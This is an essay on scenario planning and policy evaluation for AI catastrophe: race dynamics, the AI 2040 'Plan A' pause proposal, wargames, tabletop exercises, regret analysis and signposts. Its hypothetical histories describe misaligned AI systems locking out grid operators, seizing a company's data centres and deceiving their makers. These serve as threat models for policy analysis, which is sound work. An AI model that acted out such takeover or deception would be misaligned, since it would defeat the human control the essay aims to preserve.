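Readers will judge for themselves how likely each scenario is, probably by how vivid the story is. Some planners deal with this by choosing scenarios that are about equally likely. According to *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some guidelines would accept a set with chances of 25, 35 and 40 percent but not one with 1, 10 and 89 percent. This is a bad rule for catastrophic risk, because a disaster with a 1 percent chance may deserve more preparation than any other scenario in the set.

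The best compromise is usually to keep numbers out of the story and publish next to it a rough probability range for the whole class of outcomes, such as "1 to 10 percent for any lasting loss of control over a national grid by 2035". Whoever gives the range should do so before reading the story or belong to a separate team, as the underwriters do in *Dark Speculation*. If the scenarios in a set exclude one another, a writer who gives each a probability should also check that the probabilities add up to no more than 100 percent.

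### Scenarios that change what happens

All these estimates assume that publishing a scenario doesn't affect the events in it. But forecasts can influence what they predict, a problem Sarma and colleagues list among the limits of current methods for forecasting AGI. Scenarios about an AI race are the most worrying case, because a government that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too.

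Whether a story can start a race depends on what the governments want. Let two countries each choose between holding back and racing, with these invented values for one of them:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A government that puts *p* at 75 percent will hold back. If a persuasive scenario lowers its estimate to 60 percent, it will race. A rival that has read the same scenario may race too, which would make the scenario look like a good prediction.

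If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so the story would make no difference. Only something that changed the values, such as an enforceable treaty, could stop the race. People who worry about race stories and those who dismiss them may therefore disagree mainly about which of these two situations the United States and China are in.

A race story can also frighten governments into cooperating. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, both countries lose, which is an argument for slowing down. But a reader who believes in the close rivalry and not in the misaligned AI will see only a reason to go faster. It is hard to tell which reaction has been more common, since governments had many other reasons to compete over AI.

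A warning can prevent the event it describes. If a company improves its security after reading *AI 2027* and nobody steals its model, a grader will mark the theft as a failed prediction. But authors could excuse any mistake by claiming that their warning worked. To prevent that, they can write down in advance what they would expect to see if people heeded the warning, such as higher spending on security before the predicted date of the theft.

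Developers train AI systems on published text, including stories in which AI deceives its makers. It is not yet known whether such stories make that behaviour more likely. If they turn out to, developers could filter them out of the training data.

Before publishing a race scenario, a writer can ask what a defence minister in each country would do after believing only the first half. If the minister would build faster, the writer can show the harms of racing earlier, show what each side doesn't know about the other, or add a branch in which restraint is possible and explain what made it safe. Omitting a real rivalry to keep readers calm would be a mistake, because a government can't negotiate an end to a race that its advisers have left out of the scenario.

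## Testing one plan by writing or playing out what follows

A future history can test a plan as well as describe a danger. In 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a method for this called "scenario scrutiny". Someone recommending a policy tries to write a plausible future history in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. If the writer can't produce such a history, the policy probably has a fault.

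The electricity grid story from the first section can serve as an example. The government gave in to the AI system because only 40 engineers could still run the grid by hand, and it needed 600. An obvious remedy is to make the operator keep 600 of them on its staff. The history of that rule might go like this:

1. October 2029: Parliament passes the rule. The operator keeps its engineers, who now have little to do.
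2. June 2030: To save money, the operator gives them other work and stops maintaining the manual control room.
3. August 2031: The AI system locks the operator out. The engineers haven't run the grid by hand since 2029, and their control room doesn't work.

The operator never broke the staffing rule. Parliament could add a yearly drill in which the engineers run the grid for a day, but the operator would then hold it on a mild Sunday in May, when little can go wrong, so the regulator has to pick the date. Writing three lines of story has improved the policy from a staffing rule to a surprise drill.

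### What the writing exposes

The AI Futures Project gives simple examples of weak plans that fail when someone writes out what follows. Some are slogans, such as "democratic, multinational development of AGI". Anyone writing a history of that plan has to say which countries vote, what they vote on and who holds the computers. The person proposing it may not have thought about any of that.

Writing out what follows can also show that a plan relies on a bad analogy. One such plan is for governments to pay for retraining again, because workers displaced by earlier waves of automation found new kinds of work. In a history where AI does all office work, the writer has to find jobs for the accountants. They might become plumbers, or do work for which customers prefer a human. But the same AI is helping to design robots, and if retraining takes three years and robots that can fix pipes arrive in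 two, the accountants who chose plumbing will qualify too late.

A plan can also stop too soon. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the essay quotes the writer Gwern asking what the United States would do next. Suppose it wins by a year, and China responds with a crash programme. The Americans could spend that year hacking Chinese AI projects, bombing them, selling China access or just enjoying the economic growth until their lead runs out. These options lead to very different worlds, and a plan to win the race doesn't specify which one to take.

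Plans for international agreements often include an actor that ignores its own interests. Two countries that were racing before they signed will probably look for ways to cheat afterwards, so the writer has to explain what stops them. One reader of the essay objected that leaders also act on ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. The essay partly allows for this by accepting irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it. A history can therefore include a president who tears up a treaty after an insult, but not one who keeps to a ruinous treaty for no reason.

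### Does liability fail the test?

A policy can do well on all these questions and still fail to address the main problem. The essay's example is strict liability, which makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The essay imagines such a law in the *AI 2027* scenario. OpenBrain is using an AI system called Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster, without knowing whether the system is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but stopping would give China the lead. The AI Futures Project doubts that a liability law passed in 2026 would change the outcome.

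For example, suppose OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion, estimates a 10 percent chance that Agent-4 will cause a catastrophe, and expects to lose $400 billion in value by switching it off. The company can't pay out more than it has, so liability adds at most 10 percent of $1 trillion, or $100 billion, to the expected cost of keeping Agent-4 running. That is less than the $400 billion, so OpenBrain carries on. The limit is the same whether the catastrophe would do $2 trillion of damage or kill everyone, and after a takeover no court could collect the money anyway.

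Supporters of liability can answer that they are worried about misuse. In the hospital example from the section on misuse, attackers with the new model cause expected damage of $120 million a year. The developer can afford that, and the courts still work. If the developer is liable for the whole sum, it gains by buying any safeguard that halves the damage for less than $60 million a year. The AI Futures Project accepts this defence, but criticises people who fear a race and misaligned AI and still propose liability.

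Even for those people, the example is a little unfair, because it introduces the law at the worst moment of the story. A history of the law should start on the day it takes effect. If OpenBrain were liable for damage done with a stolen model, it might guard its models better, and China might never steal the one that closes the gap. A company with a longer lead can stop more easily. Whether liability would improve security that much is debatable, but starting the history earlier at least lets the writer see that this is the question to debate.

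### AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project applies the method to its own advice. It presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project expects superintelligence in 2030 by default, but in the scenario the United States and China delay it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the main steps:

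1. In the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint regulation of AI, and China agrees.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect.
3. Companies keep improving their AI up to a limit, which both countries raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, progress pauses at roughly the level of the best human experts. For several years, huge numbers of these AI systems work under guard on ways to prevent misalignment.
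5. Around 2040, once people are very confident in the AI systems, they give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Humans still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows.

The story deliberately exempts only the United States from the rule about incentives. The United States makes only good decisions, while every other country does what serves it best, including trying to cheat. So the story can test whether the plan would work if the United States adopted it, but not whether it would do so. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

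Writing this story exposed an inconsistency, another weakness on the essay's list, and led to the addition of the early crash programme to develop technology for checking compliance. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology would take one or two years to develop. In the scenario, the president chooses a plan in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Engineers who began work only after that choice might finish too late, so they have to start by 2027 or 2028, before anyone knows whether there will be a deal. The interview puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, which is cheap for keeping a deal possible.

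Asking what happens next also led the authors to limit the pause, and they want to finish the work within a decade or two. Inspectors would miss perhaps 1.5 percent of existing chips, and a country using those in secret might need a little over a decade to build a dangerous AI. Treaties also break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and by Astral Codex Ten's count, the 2015 deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Finally, better chips and algorithms would eventually let somebody train a dangerous AI on a small, easily hidden computer.

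The longer the deal had lasted, the worse its collapse would be, because the world would have accumulated more computing power. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a renewed race might start with 10 or even 100 times as much. Plan A therefore proposes that the data centres built after the deal should be destroyed if it collapses. Each country would be able to destroy the other's, as in nuclear deterrence.

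The AI Futures Project sketches four alternatives to Plan A. In Plan B, the United States sabotages its rivals to gain time. In Plan C, it uses up its lead on safety work, much as in *AI 2027*. In Plan D, it races. Plan S is a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, the AI Futures Project conceded that Plan S might even be better than Plan A, but it expects that governments would be hard to persuade and that a shutdown wouldn't last.

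A reader of the Plan A announcement noticed that the scenario leaves out the option of the American government taking over the AI companies. The government has legal powers it could use, the companies are unpopular, and the scenario's 2028 presidential candidates compete to offer dramatic ideas. A candidate who followed the incentives would surely consider a takeover. This is Plan A's own question about equilibrium, and the plan needs an answer because it relies on many competing companies.

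### The critics of Plan A

Many critics reject the premise that superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, Plan A requires large sacrifices for no benefit. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, collects dozens of responses and treats this as the most important objection. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure which side is right, suggests that both sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have rushed past earlier red lines.

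Others accept the premise but doubt that both countries would agree to a deal. China may refuse one that keeps it behind the United States, and the United States may refuse one that doesn't. The paper answers that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. But China may not believe that it is losing. It leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots, and the United States leads in AI by a matter of months. The paper accepts that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, and adds that the United States would then have more. Even if both answers are right, there might be no date on which both countries wanted the deal.

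The most damaging criticism is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. Suppose Chinese inspectors think that an American company's new training method is dangerous, and the Americans disagree. In the story, governments argue and bargain, and the more powerful ones have more influence. If bargaining fails, either country can wreck the other's data centres, but it would lose its own. The trigger would be a judgement by experts who disagree with one another, which is less clear than the trigger in nuclear deterrence, a missile launch that radar can detect. The authors reply that they discussed adding more structure, that muddling through with full information would still beat the present situation, and that they would welcome a better proposal. That is candid, but the story is supposed to test the plan by showing what happens next, and here it relies on governments being sensible.

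The technologist Ramez Naam objects that the plan is authoritarian in practice, whatever its intentions, because governments could monitor most computing at a time when almost all work passes through AI. The authors reply that surveillance would probably be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have the best AI. They also say the plan would work tolerably without its ban on new downloadable models and with far more computing reserved for private use. This concession is useful because it identifies restrictions the plan can do without, but a government might still keep them. Whoever runs the inspections would benefit from a version of Plan A without its privacy protections, and the story doesn't fully explain what would stop them from choosing it.

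Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fears that people working with AI on alignment would settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He still sees some value in trying, since the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown. Plan A allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15 percent. Given the 5 to 20 percent chance that something like the plan happens, the chance that it happens and avoids catastrophe is 4 to 17 percent.

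Richard Ngo, who helped improve the drafts, criticises the form of Plan A, calling it an optimistic forecast in which readers can't tell what its writers expect from what they hope for. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, pointed to a supplement that separates the two. Anyone testing a plan this way would do better to mark the difference in the story itself, because the plan's success depends on every lucky event that the writer hasn't argued for.

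### Letting other people choose the moves

The writer of a history plays every part, including the people who want the plan to fail, while a role-play exercise gives those parts to other people. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research on forecasting how the parties to real conflicts would act. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in each side's place, but groups that acted out the roles and dealt with one another predicted the real decisions much more accurately.

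Avin and colleagues developed a game about AI, now called *Intelligence Rising*, and tried it at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people. In the early games, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. A later version has eight roles: the president and defence chief of each of the United States and China, and the chief executive and head of research of each of Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the players negotiate, then choose public and secret actions. They also assign a limited supply of researchers to a tree of technologies, and dice rolls determine whether the research succeeds.

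Early players were told to make about one action in ten something they thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening. The same instruction would help writers, as a simple remedy for Lifland's worry about histories in which only the most likely thing ever happens.

In almost all the games, players spent everything they could on more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had already caused trouble. Good outcomes for everyone often required cooperation on safety, which was easier if it started early or if a common threat appeared. This evidence counts against plans that rely on voluntary restraint. But giving players a technology tree also encourages them to advance through it, so the rules may explain some of this spending. By 2024, the facilitators had run 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play.

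The AI Futures Project's own exercise includes a player for the AI. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes Adler's experience in that role. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, and the AI becomes more capable over time. The player begins by rolling dice to set the AI's goals, since nobody knows what goals a real system would have. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would have had better plans than his. A plan that fails against a human player would probably also fail against something cleverer, but success in the game is only weak evidence that a plan would succeed in reality.

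Players also find consequences that an author might overlook. In one game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, and Taiwan became more important because most advanced chips are made there. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, destroying 70 units raises a month of Taiwan's output from 3 percent of the world's total to 10 percent. A player with a navy would look at Taiwan next, but an author who wanted the strikes to end the race could easily leave that step out.

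### Exercises for governments

RAND runs a series of shorter exercises called *Infinite Potential*. In the one described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), players face a crisis that could also be an early sign of a much larger change, and a facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor. According to Girven, the team had run nine such scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025. Each session lasted two hours, and the total was 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session.

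Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times. Players act as a committee of senior American officials and recommend a response. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario about biological misuse ten times with 119 participants. It includes a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet.

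These exercises put the players on one government's side, so they test how well that government makes decisions more than how its rivals would probably react. They are good for finding out that no plan exists. After a simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, a participant, Peter Huang, said there was no plan or manual for any of the crises, though he doubted that anybody could write one to cover them all. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

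### How games mislead

The choice of roles can decide the result. One player took part in two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise. In the first, the American government was unusually worried and competent, as in Plan A, and humans won easily because they managed to pause. In the second, China was the worried and competent one, and the AI systems won easily because China had too little computing power and influence to make anyone else stop. The first result supports Plan A only for a world where the American president is already as worried and competent as the plan requires.

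The second result might also have depended more on who played China than on China's position. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. One game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The organisers would have to give the same role to several people, and ideally give the same person several roles.

Roles also change people's judgement. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given identical data made different forecasts depending on their assigned role. This effect helps a player think like a defence minister, but it makes the player a poor judge of whether the plan is good. Players also know some jobs better than others. Most people know roughly what an American president can do, but few know how the head of an AI laboratory spends the day. A game with only presidents and chief executives also leaves out what other people might do, such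 as organise a strike.

Facilitators have even more influence, because they decide whether a cyberattack succeeds and how fast AI improves. If the facilitator expects a fast take-off, the players will experience one, and they may leave thinking they have seen evidence for it. At the end of every game, Avin and colleagues tell players that the fast timetable is an assumption and ask which of the facilitator's decisions they disagreed with. Running the same game under a second facilitator who expects slower progress would be a stronger check.

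Finally, the samples are small. An outcome with a 25 percent chance in each game has about a 32 percent chance of never occurring in four games, and about a 6 percent chance of never occurring in ten. The games also aren't fully independent if they share a scenario and a facilitator. So a move that players make once is worth studying, but the share of games in which they make it is a poor estimate of its probability.

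### What passing proves

If a plan passes, the planner has found one scenario in which it works. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a builder for a blueprint. A client can reject a builder who has none, but a blueprint alone isn't enough reason to hire one. The plan may work only in that scenario, and another plan may work better there. A deal that succeeds only if China signs within a year could be a worse choice than domestic regulation that helps somewhat whether or not China signs. To find out, the planner has to compare both across many scenarios.

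Passing can also make authors too confident. After filling in so much detail, they may not notice the parts they skipped, such as the procedure for disputes in Plan A. An opponent of the plan is more likely to notice these gaps, so it makes sense to ask one to write the second history.

Small policies are harder to test than grand plans. Suppose a law would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 19 percent. That would be a great achievement, but the ending would stay the same in 99 of every 100 histories. Measuring the effect with games would also be impractical. Researchers would need about 25,000 games with the law and another 25,000 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

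The AI Futures Project suggests looking for a history in which a small policy changes the ending, then asking how likely that history is and how much the writer had to contrive to reach it. Take legal protection for whistleblowers, one of the smaller measures that Plan A calls for soon. In *AI 2027*, someone leaks a memo shortly before the committee votes. With better protection, the leak might come months earlier and leave time for outside tests. For the law to change the ending, an employee must have good evidence early, stay silent without the law but speak with it, and find a committee willing to act. If those conditions have chances of 50, 40 and 30 percent, each given the ones before, the law changes the ending in 6 percent of such histories. That may well justify a low-cost law, although a story built around the leak would make the law look decisive.

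## Comparing policies across many scenarios

Robust decision making is a method for comparing policies across many futures. Planners score each policy in each of several scenarios and apply an explicit rule to the scores. They then look at where the leading policy does badly, and improve it or try another. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the early 2000s for problems with deep uncertainty.

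Governments more often rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this approach failing. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes two typical failures under deep uncertainty. Either people can't agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they settle on a plan that fails when events turn out differently than expected.

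### Three policies in four scenarios

The scores in this example are invented. They run from 0 to 10, and higher is better. Model testing means a government tests AI systems before release. Under a verified compute agreement, countries limit the largest training runs and inspect one another's chips. Emergency response capacity is the staff, legal powers and equipment needed to contain an AI crisis.

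| Policy | Slow progress | Widespread misuse | Fast takeover | Concentrated power | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Verified compute agreement | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.25 | 4 |
| Emergency response capacity | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4.75 | 3 |

The agreement has the best average and the best worst case. A third rule uses regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario. In the slow progress scenario, for example, the best score is 7 and the agreement scores 4, so its regret is 3. Under this rule, the best policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest.

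| Policy | Slow progress | Widespread misuse | Fast takeover | Concentrated power | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Verified compute agreement | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Emergency response capacity | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The agreement wins again. But the three rules often disagree, and each has a weakness.

The plain average treats all four scenarios as equally likely, although nobody has shown that they are. If the chance of a fast takeover were below one in six, and the other three scenarios were equally likely, emergency response capacity would have the best average. An official who put the chance of a fast takeover at 10 percent would therefore choose a different policy from one who put it at 30 percent.

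The worst-case rule uses only each policy's lowest score. A policy that scored 3 in every scenario would tie with emergency response capacity, which scores 3 at worst but 6 and 7 in other scenarios. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the economy and the climate, finds that this rule often leads to overly conservative choices.

Regret measures what a planner loses by choosing the wrong policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to compare climate policies derived from 100 different models, calculating how much each policy would lose if another model were right. Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret favours faster cuts in emissions.

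A weakness of regret is that the ranking depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds subsidies for using AI, which score 9 in slow progress and 1 in every other scenario. Their maximum regret is 7, so nobody should choose them. But adding them raises the best score in slow progress from 7 to 9, which raises the agreement's maximum regret from 3 to 5. Model testing, whose maximum regret is still 4, now ranks first. A lobbyist could change the result by proposing a policy that nobody intends to adopt, so planners should remove hopeless options before calculating regret.

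### What a future history does to the scores

The agreement's 8 in the fast takeover comes from imagining a world in which the agreement is already working. A short future history tests whether it would be working in time:

1. January 2028: AI systems take over most AI research at the leading company.
2. May 2028: Alarmed governments sign the agreement and start developing devices to check how each country uses its chips.
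3. February 2029: A misaligned AI system takes control of the leading company's data centres.
4. November 2029: The first devices would have been ready.

Verification arrives nine months too late. The agreement still persuades some companies to slow down, so its score falls to 3, not to zero. The best score in the fast takeover is now model testing's 4, and the regrets change:

| Policy | Slow progress | Widespread misuse | Fast takeover | Concentrated power | Maximum regret |
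|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Verified compute agreement | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Emergency response capacity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Emergency response capacity now has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the best average, and its worst case is equal to the agreement's.

The snapshots provide the range of conditions, and the history shows whether a policy can be ready for them. A planner with only the snapshots would have chosen an agreement that arrives too late, while one with only the history would have chosen model testing, which does best in a fast takeover but has the largest maximum regret across the four scenarios.

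Emergency response capacity has not become better at stopping a takeover, though. Its score against a takeover is still 3, and its regret fell from 5 to 1 only because the alternatives are now nearly as bad. Planners should publish both scores and regrets, because a minister who sees only the regrets could easily mistake the least bad policy for a good one.

The history also suggests starting work on the devices before governments are ready to sign, as Plan A does. If starting early raised the agreement's score in the fast takeover above 6 without lowering its other scores, the agreement would rank first again. This reasoning applies scenario scrutiny to one column of the table.

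### Choosing the scenarios

Katzke's Convergence Analysis review of scenario planning compares methods for choosing scenarios. The methods differ in how they use "strategic parameters", the uncertain features of the world that affect which policies make sense. The simplest method varies only one parameter. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, considered business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five years. Anthropic has planned for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases of how hard it is to make AI safe. Combining each case in one set with each case in the other would give nine scenarios.

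Hua and Belfield used more parameters to examine whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. Four parameters had three possible values and one had six, which gives 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations. They mostly considered one parameter at a time, which needs only 18 judgements.

Assessing factors separately can hide their combined effect. AGI in 20 years would give people longer to prepare than AGI in five, but if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, waiting may only delay its benefits. A policy of slowing AI down could therefore deserve a high score in one scenario and a low one in another with the same timeline.

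Katzke thinks people can reason through the combinations of about four to six parameters at most. Beyond that, a program can group the combinations, as Kilian and colleagues did, or analysts can draw a map of causes. One such map, by Clarke and colleagues, has 26 parameters, each with its own smaller model. Analysts can represent a policy as a change to one parameter and trace its effect on the chance of catastrophe through the map. But the map takes a lot of work, and one wrong link can spoil the result.

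Planners also have to choose whether to score a policy by how well it blocks the routes to catastrophe or by how much it helps to realise a "theory of victory", a description of how humanity avoids catastrophe. Katzke suggests that a theory of victory may be more useful because aiming at one outcome is easier than avoiding many. Aiming at one outcome works only if that outcome is achievable in most of the scenarios.

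### When the scenario is itself a policy

The UK scenarios leave out new British policies so that officials can test them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, do the opposite and define each scenario by how governments respond to AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers the current path likely to end in human extinction. They rate four responses on four risks:

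| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies carry on with little interference | High | High | Mid | Mid |
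| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold back for fear that rivals will wreck their projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt is at least as good as every alternative in every column, so none of the three rules is needed to choose it. The dispute is over whether countries would agree to a halt and keep to it. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the ratings are for a halt already in place. A fair comparison needs a row for attempting a halt, including what happens if the attempt fails. An attempt that ended in a broken treaty and a secret arms race might deserve a "high" for war.

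Still, defining scenarios this way helps show how one regime could turn into another. Barnett and Scher doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will want more control once AI becomes important to their armies. Threat of Sabotage works only if countries can see and reach one another's AI projects. If they cooperate to keep that access, they may end up with something close to an off switch.

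They also separate building an off switch from using it. A government that doubts the danger of misaligned AI might still want to be able to shut down a terrorist's AI project. In their list of about 400 research questions, they similarly mark some work, such as emergency response plans, as useful under all four regimes, so a funder could support it without first deciding which regime is best or most likely.

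### A pilot with real government capabilities

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a small trial of capability-based planning for AI. Defence planners have long used this approach to work out what a government must be able to do across many futures, instead of predicting which future is most likely.

The team covered four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human approved the decisive action. Three features give 2³ = 8 scenarios per class, or 32 in all, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 28 or 29. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team picked the most severe.

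They described each capability as an action and a target, such as cutting off AI systems that are already in use. Then they asked three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?

They also scored effectiveness and harmful side effects separately, each from 1 to 3. Shutting down every data centre, for instance, might be both highly effective and highly damaging, and averaging the two scores would make it look the same as a harmless measure that does little.

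The team then counted the scenarios in which each capability passed each of five rules:

| Rule | What the capability must do |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at a cost only in money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute |
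| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

"No-regret" here means useful without backfiring. The pilot did not calculate regret as in the worked example, and three-point scales would be a poor basis for it. Calculating regret means subtracting scores, which makes sense only if the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under every rule except "decisive only". This suggests that coordination is useful in many crises but rarely enough to end one. Under "decisive only", mobilising institutions passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use passed in 32 percent, more than any other capability.

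Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if rankings stay this stable, a government could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. It could start by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, which costs little. But the stability may come partly from the rules themselves. A partly effective capability is enough under all four rules that gave similar rankings, and only the rule that gave a different ranking requires more.

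The pilot also found that in 62 percent of the combinations of loss-of-control scenario and capability, the government would need something it could not improvise and would have to prepare in advance. The figure was 36 percent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government with 11 of them might still fail.

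### How far to trust the pilot

The team presents these results only as illustrations of the method. It listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, and none of these received more than two ratings. If two raters disagree, there is no way to tell which of them is unusual. With 28 scenarios, a result of 4 percent means a single scenario, so one changed rating could double it or reduce it to zero. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would require 1,820 assessments from each rater, each with up to five parts. Language models could do some of this, but only after someone has checked their ratings against those of human experts.

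More raters would not correct a biased list of scenarios. The American government once derived a list of the capabilities it needed from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which were related to terrorism. By a simple count, a capability that helped only against terrorism would have been useful in 80 percent of the scenarios, and one that helped against everything else in only 20 percent. Leaving out weights doesn't avoid this problem, because each type of threat is then weighted by the number of scenarios that involve it.

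In the worked example, too, adding two duplicates of the widespread misuse scenario to the original table would give emergency response capacity the best average, 5.5 against 4.8 for the agreement. The maximum regrets would not change, because the duplicates only repeat regrets already in the table. Planners who worry about duplicates therefore have a reason to compare policies by maximum regret, although a single badly chosen extreme scenario can then decide the result.

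The pilot accounted for timing systematically, using the same reasoning that lowered the agreement's rating from 8 to 3. Each scenario included a short sequence of events, which raters split into moments. They rated a capability's effectiveness at the earliest moment when a government would know that it should use the capability, agree to do so and be able to reach the target. To judge whether the government could improvise the capability, they looked for the last moment before delay would make it less effective or more harmful.

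However, the method shows only what a government should have, not when to start building it.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, agreed in advance, that shows which scenario is unfolding or that a plan needs review. In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose two that would call longer timelines into question. One is AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. They also recommend tracking AI's performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems, its economic effects, spending on computing power, and abilities that matter to national security.

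They think crossing a signpost should start a review rather than set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and many other supposed milestones without dramatic changes in policy, partly because people disputed what each one meant. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. A government could hold a review and then do nothing, so it helps to agree in advance who will hold it and by what date they must decide.

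Different policies need different signposts. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on an AI system's capabilities before release, and would base help for workers on observed job losses and wages. But a retraining programme or a better system of unemployment insurance takes years to set up, so the government has to build it before the losses appear.

### Where the signposts stand in late 2026

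AI has not clearly reached the signpost for software projects. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, after about 1.6 more doublings. But they would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, even tasks with easily checked answers.

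Work that requires judgement is harder for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 35 percent of research tasks of four to eight hours on their own in October, up from 13 percent in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that AI's performance in real work is falling further behind the forecasts based on tests. A planner could reasonably use the test results as an early warning and the company data to decide whether AI has passed the signpost.

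Whether AI has passed the 50 percent signpost depends on the meaning of "substantially automated". Anthropic rates its own AI research and development on a scale of automation. The figures for August 2026, from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, give three different answers:

| Meaning of "automated" | Share of Anthropic's work | Above 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does at least large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 90% | Yes |
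| AI does most of a task from a brief instruction, and a human supervises | 26% | No |
| AI does everything without a human | None | No |

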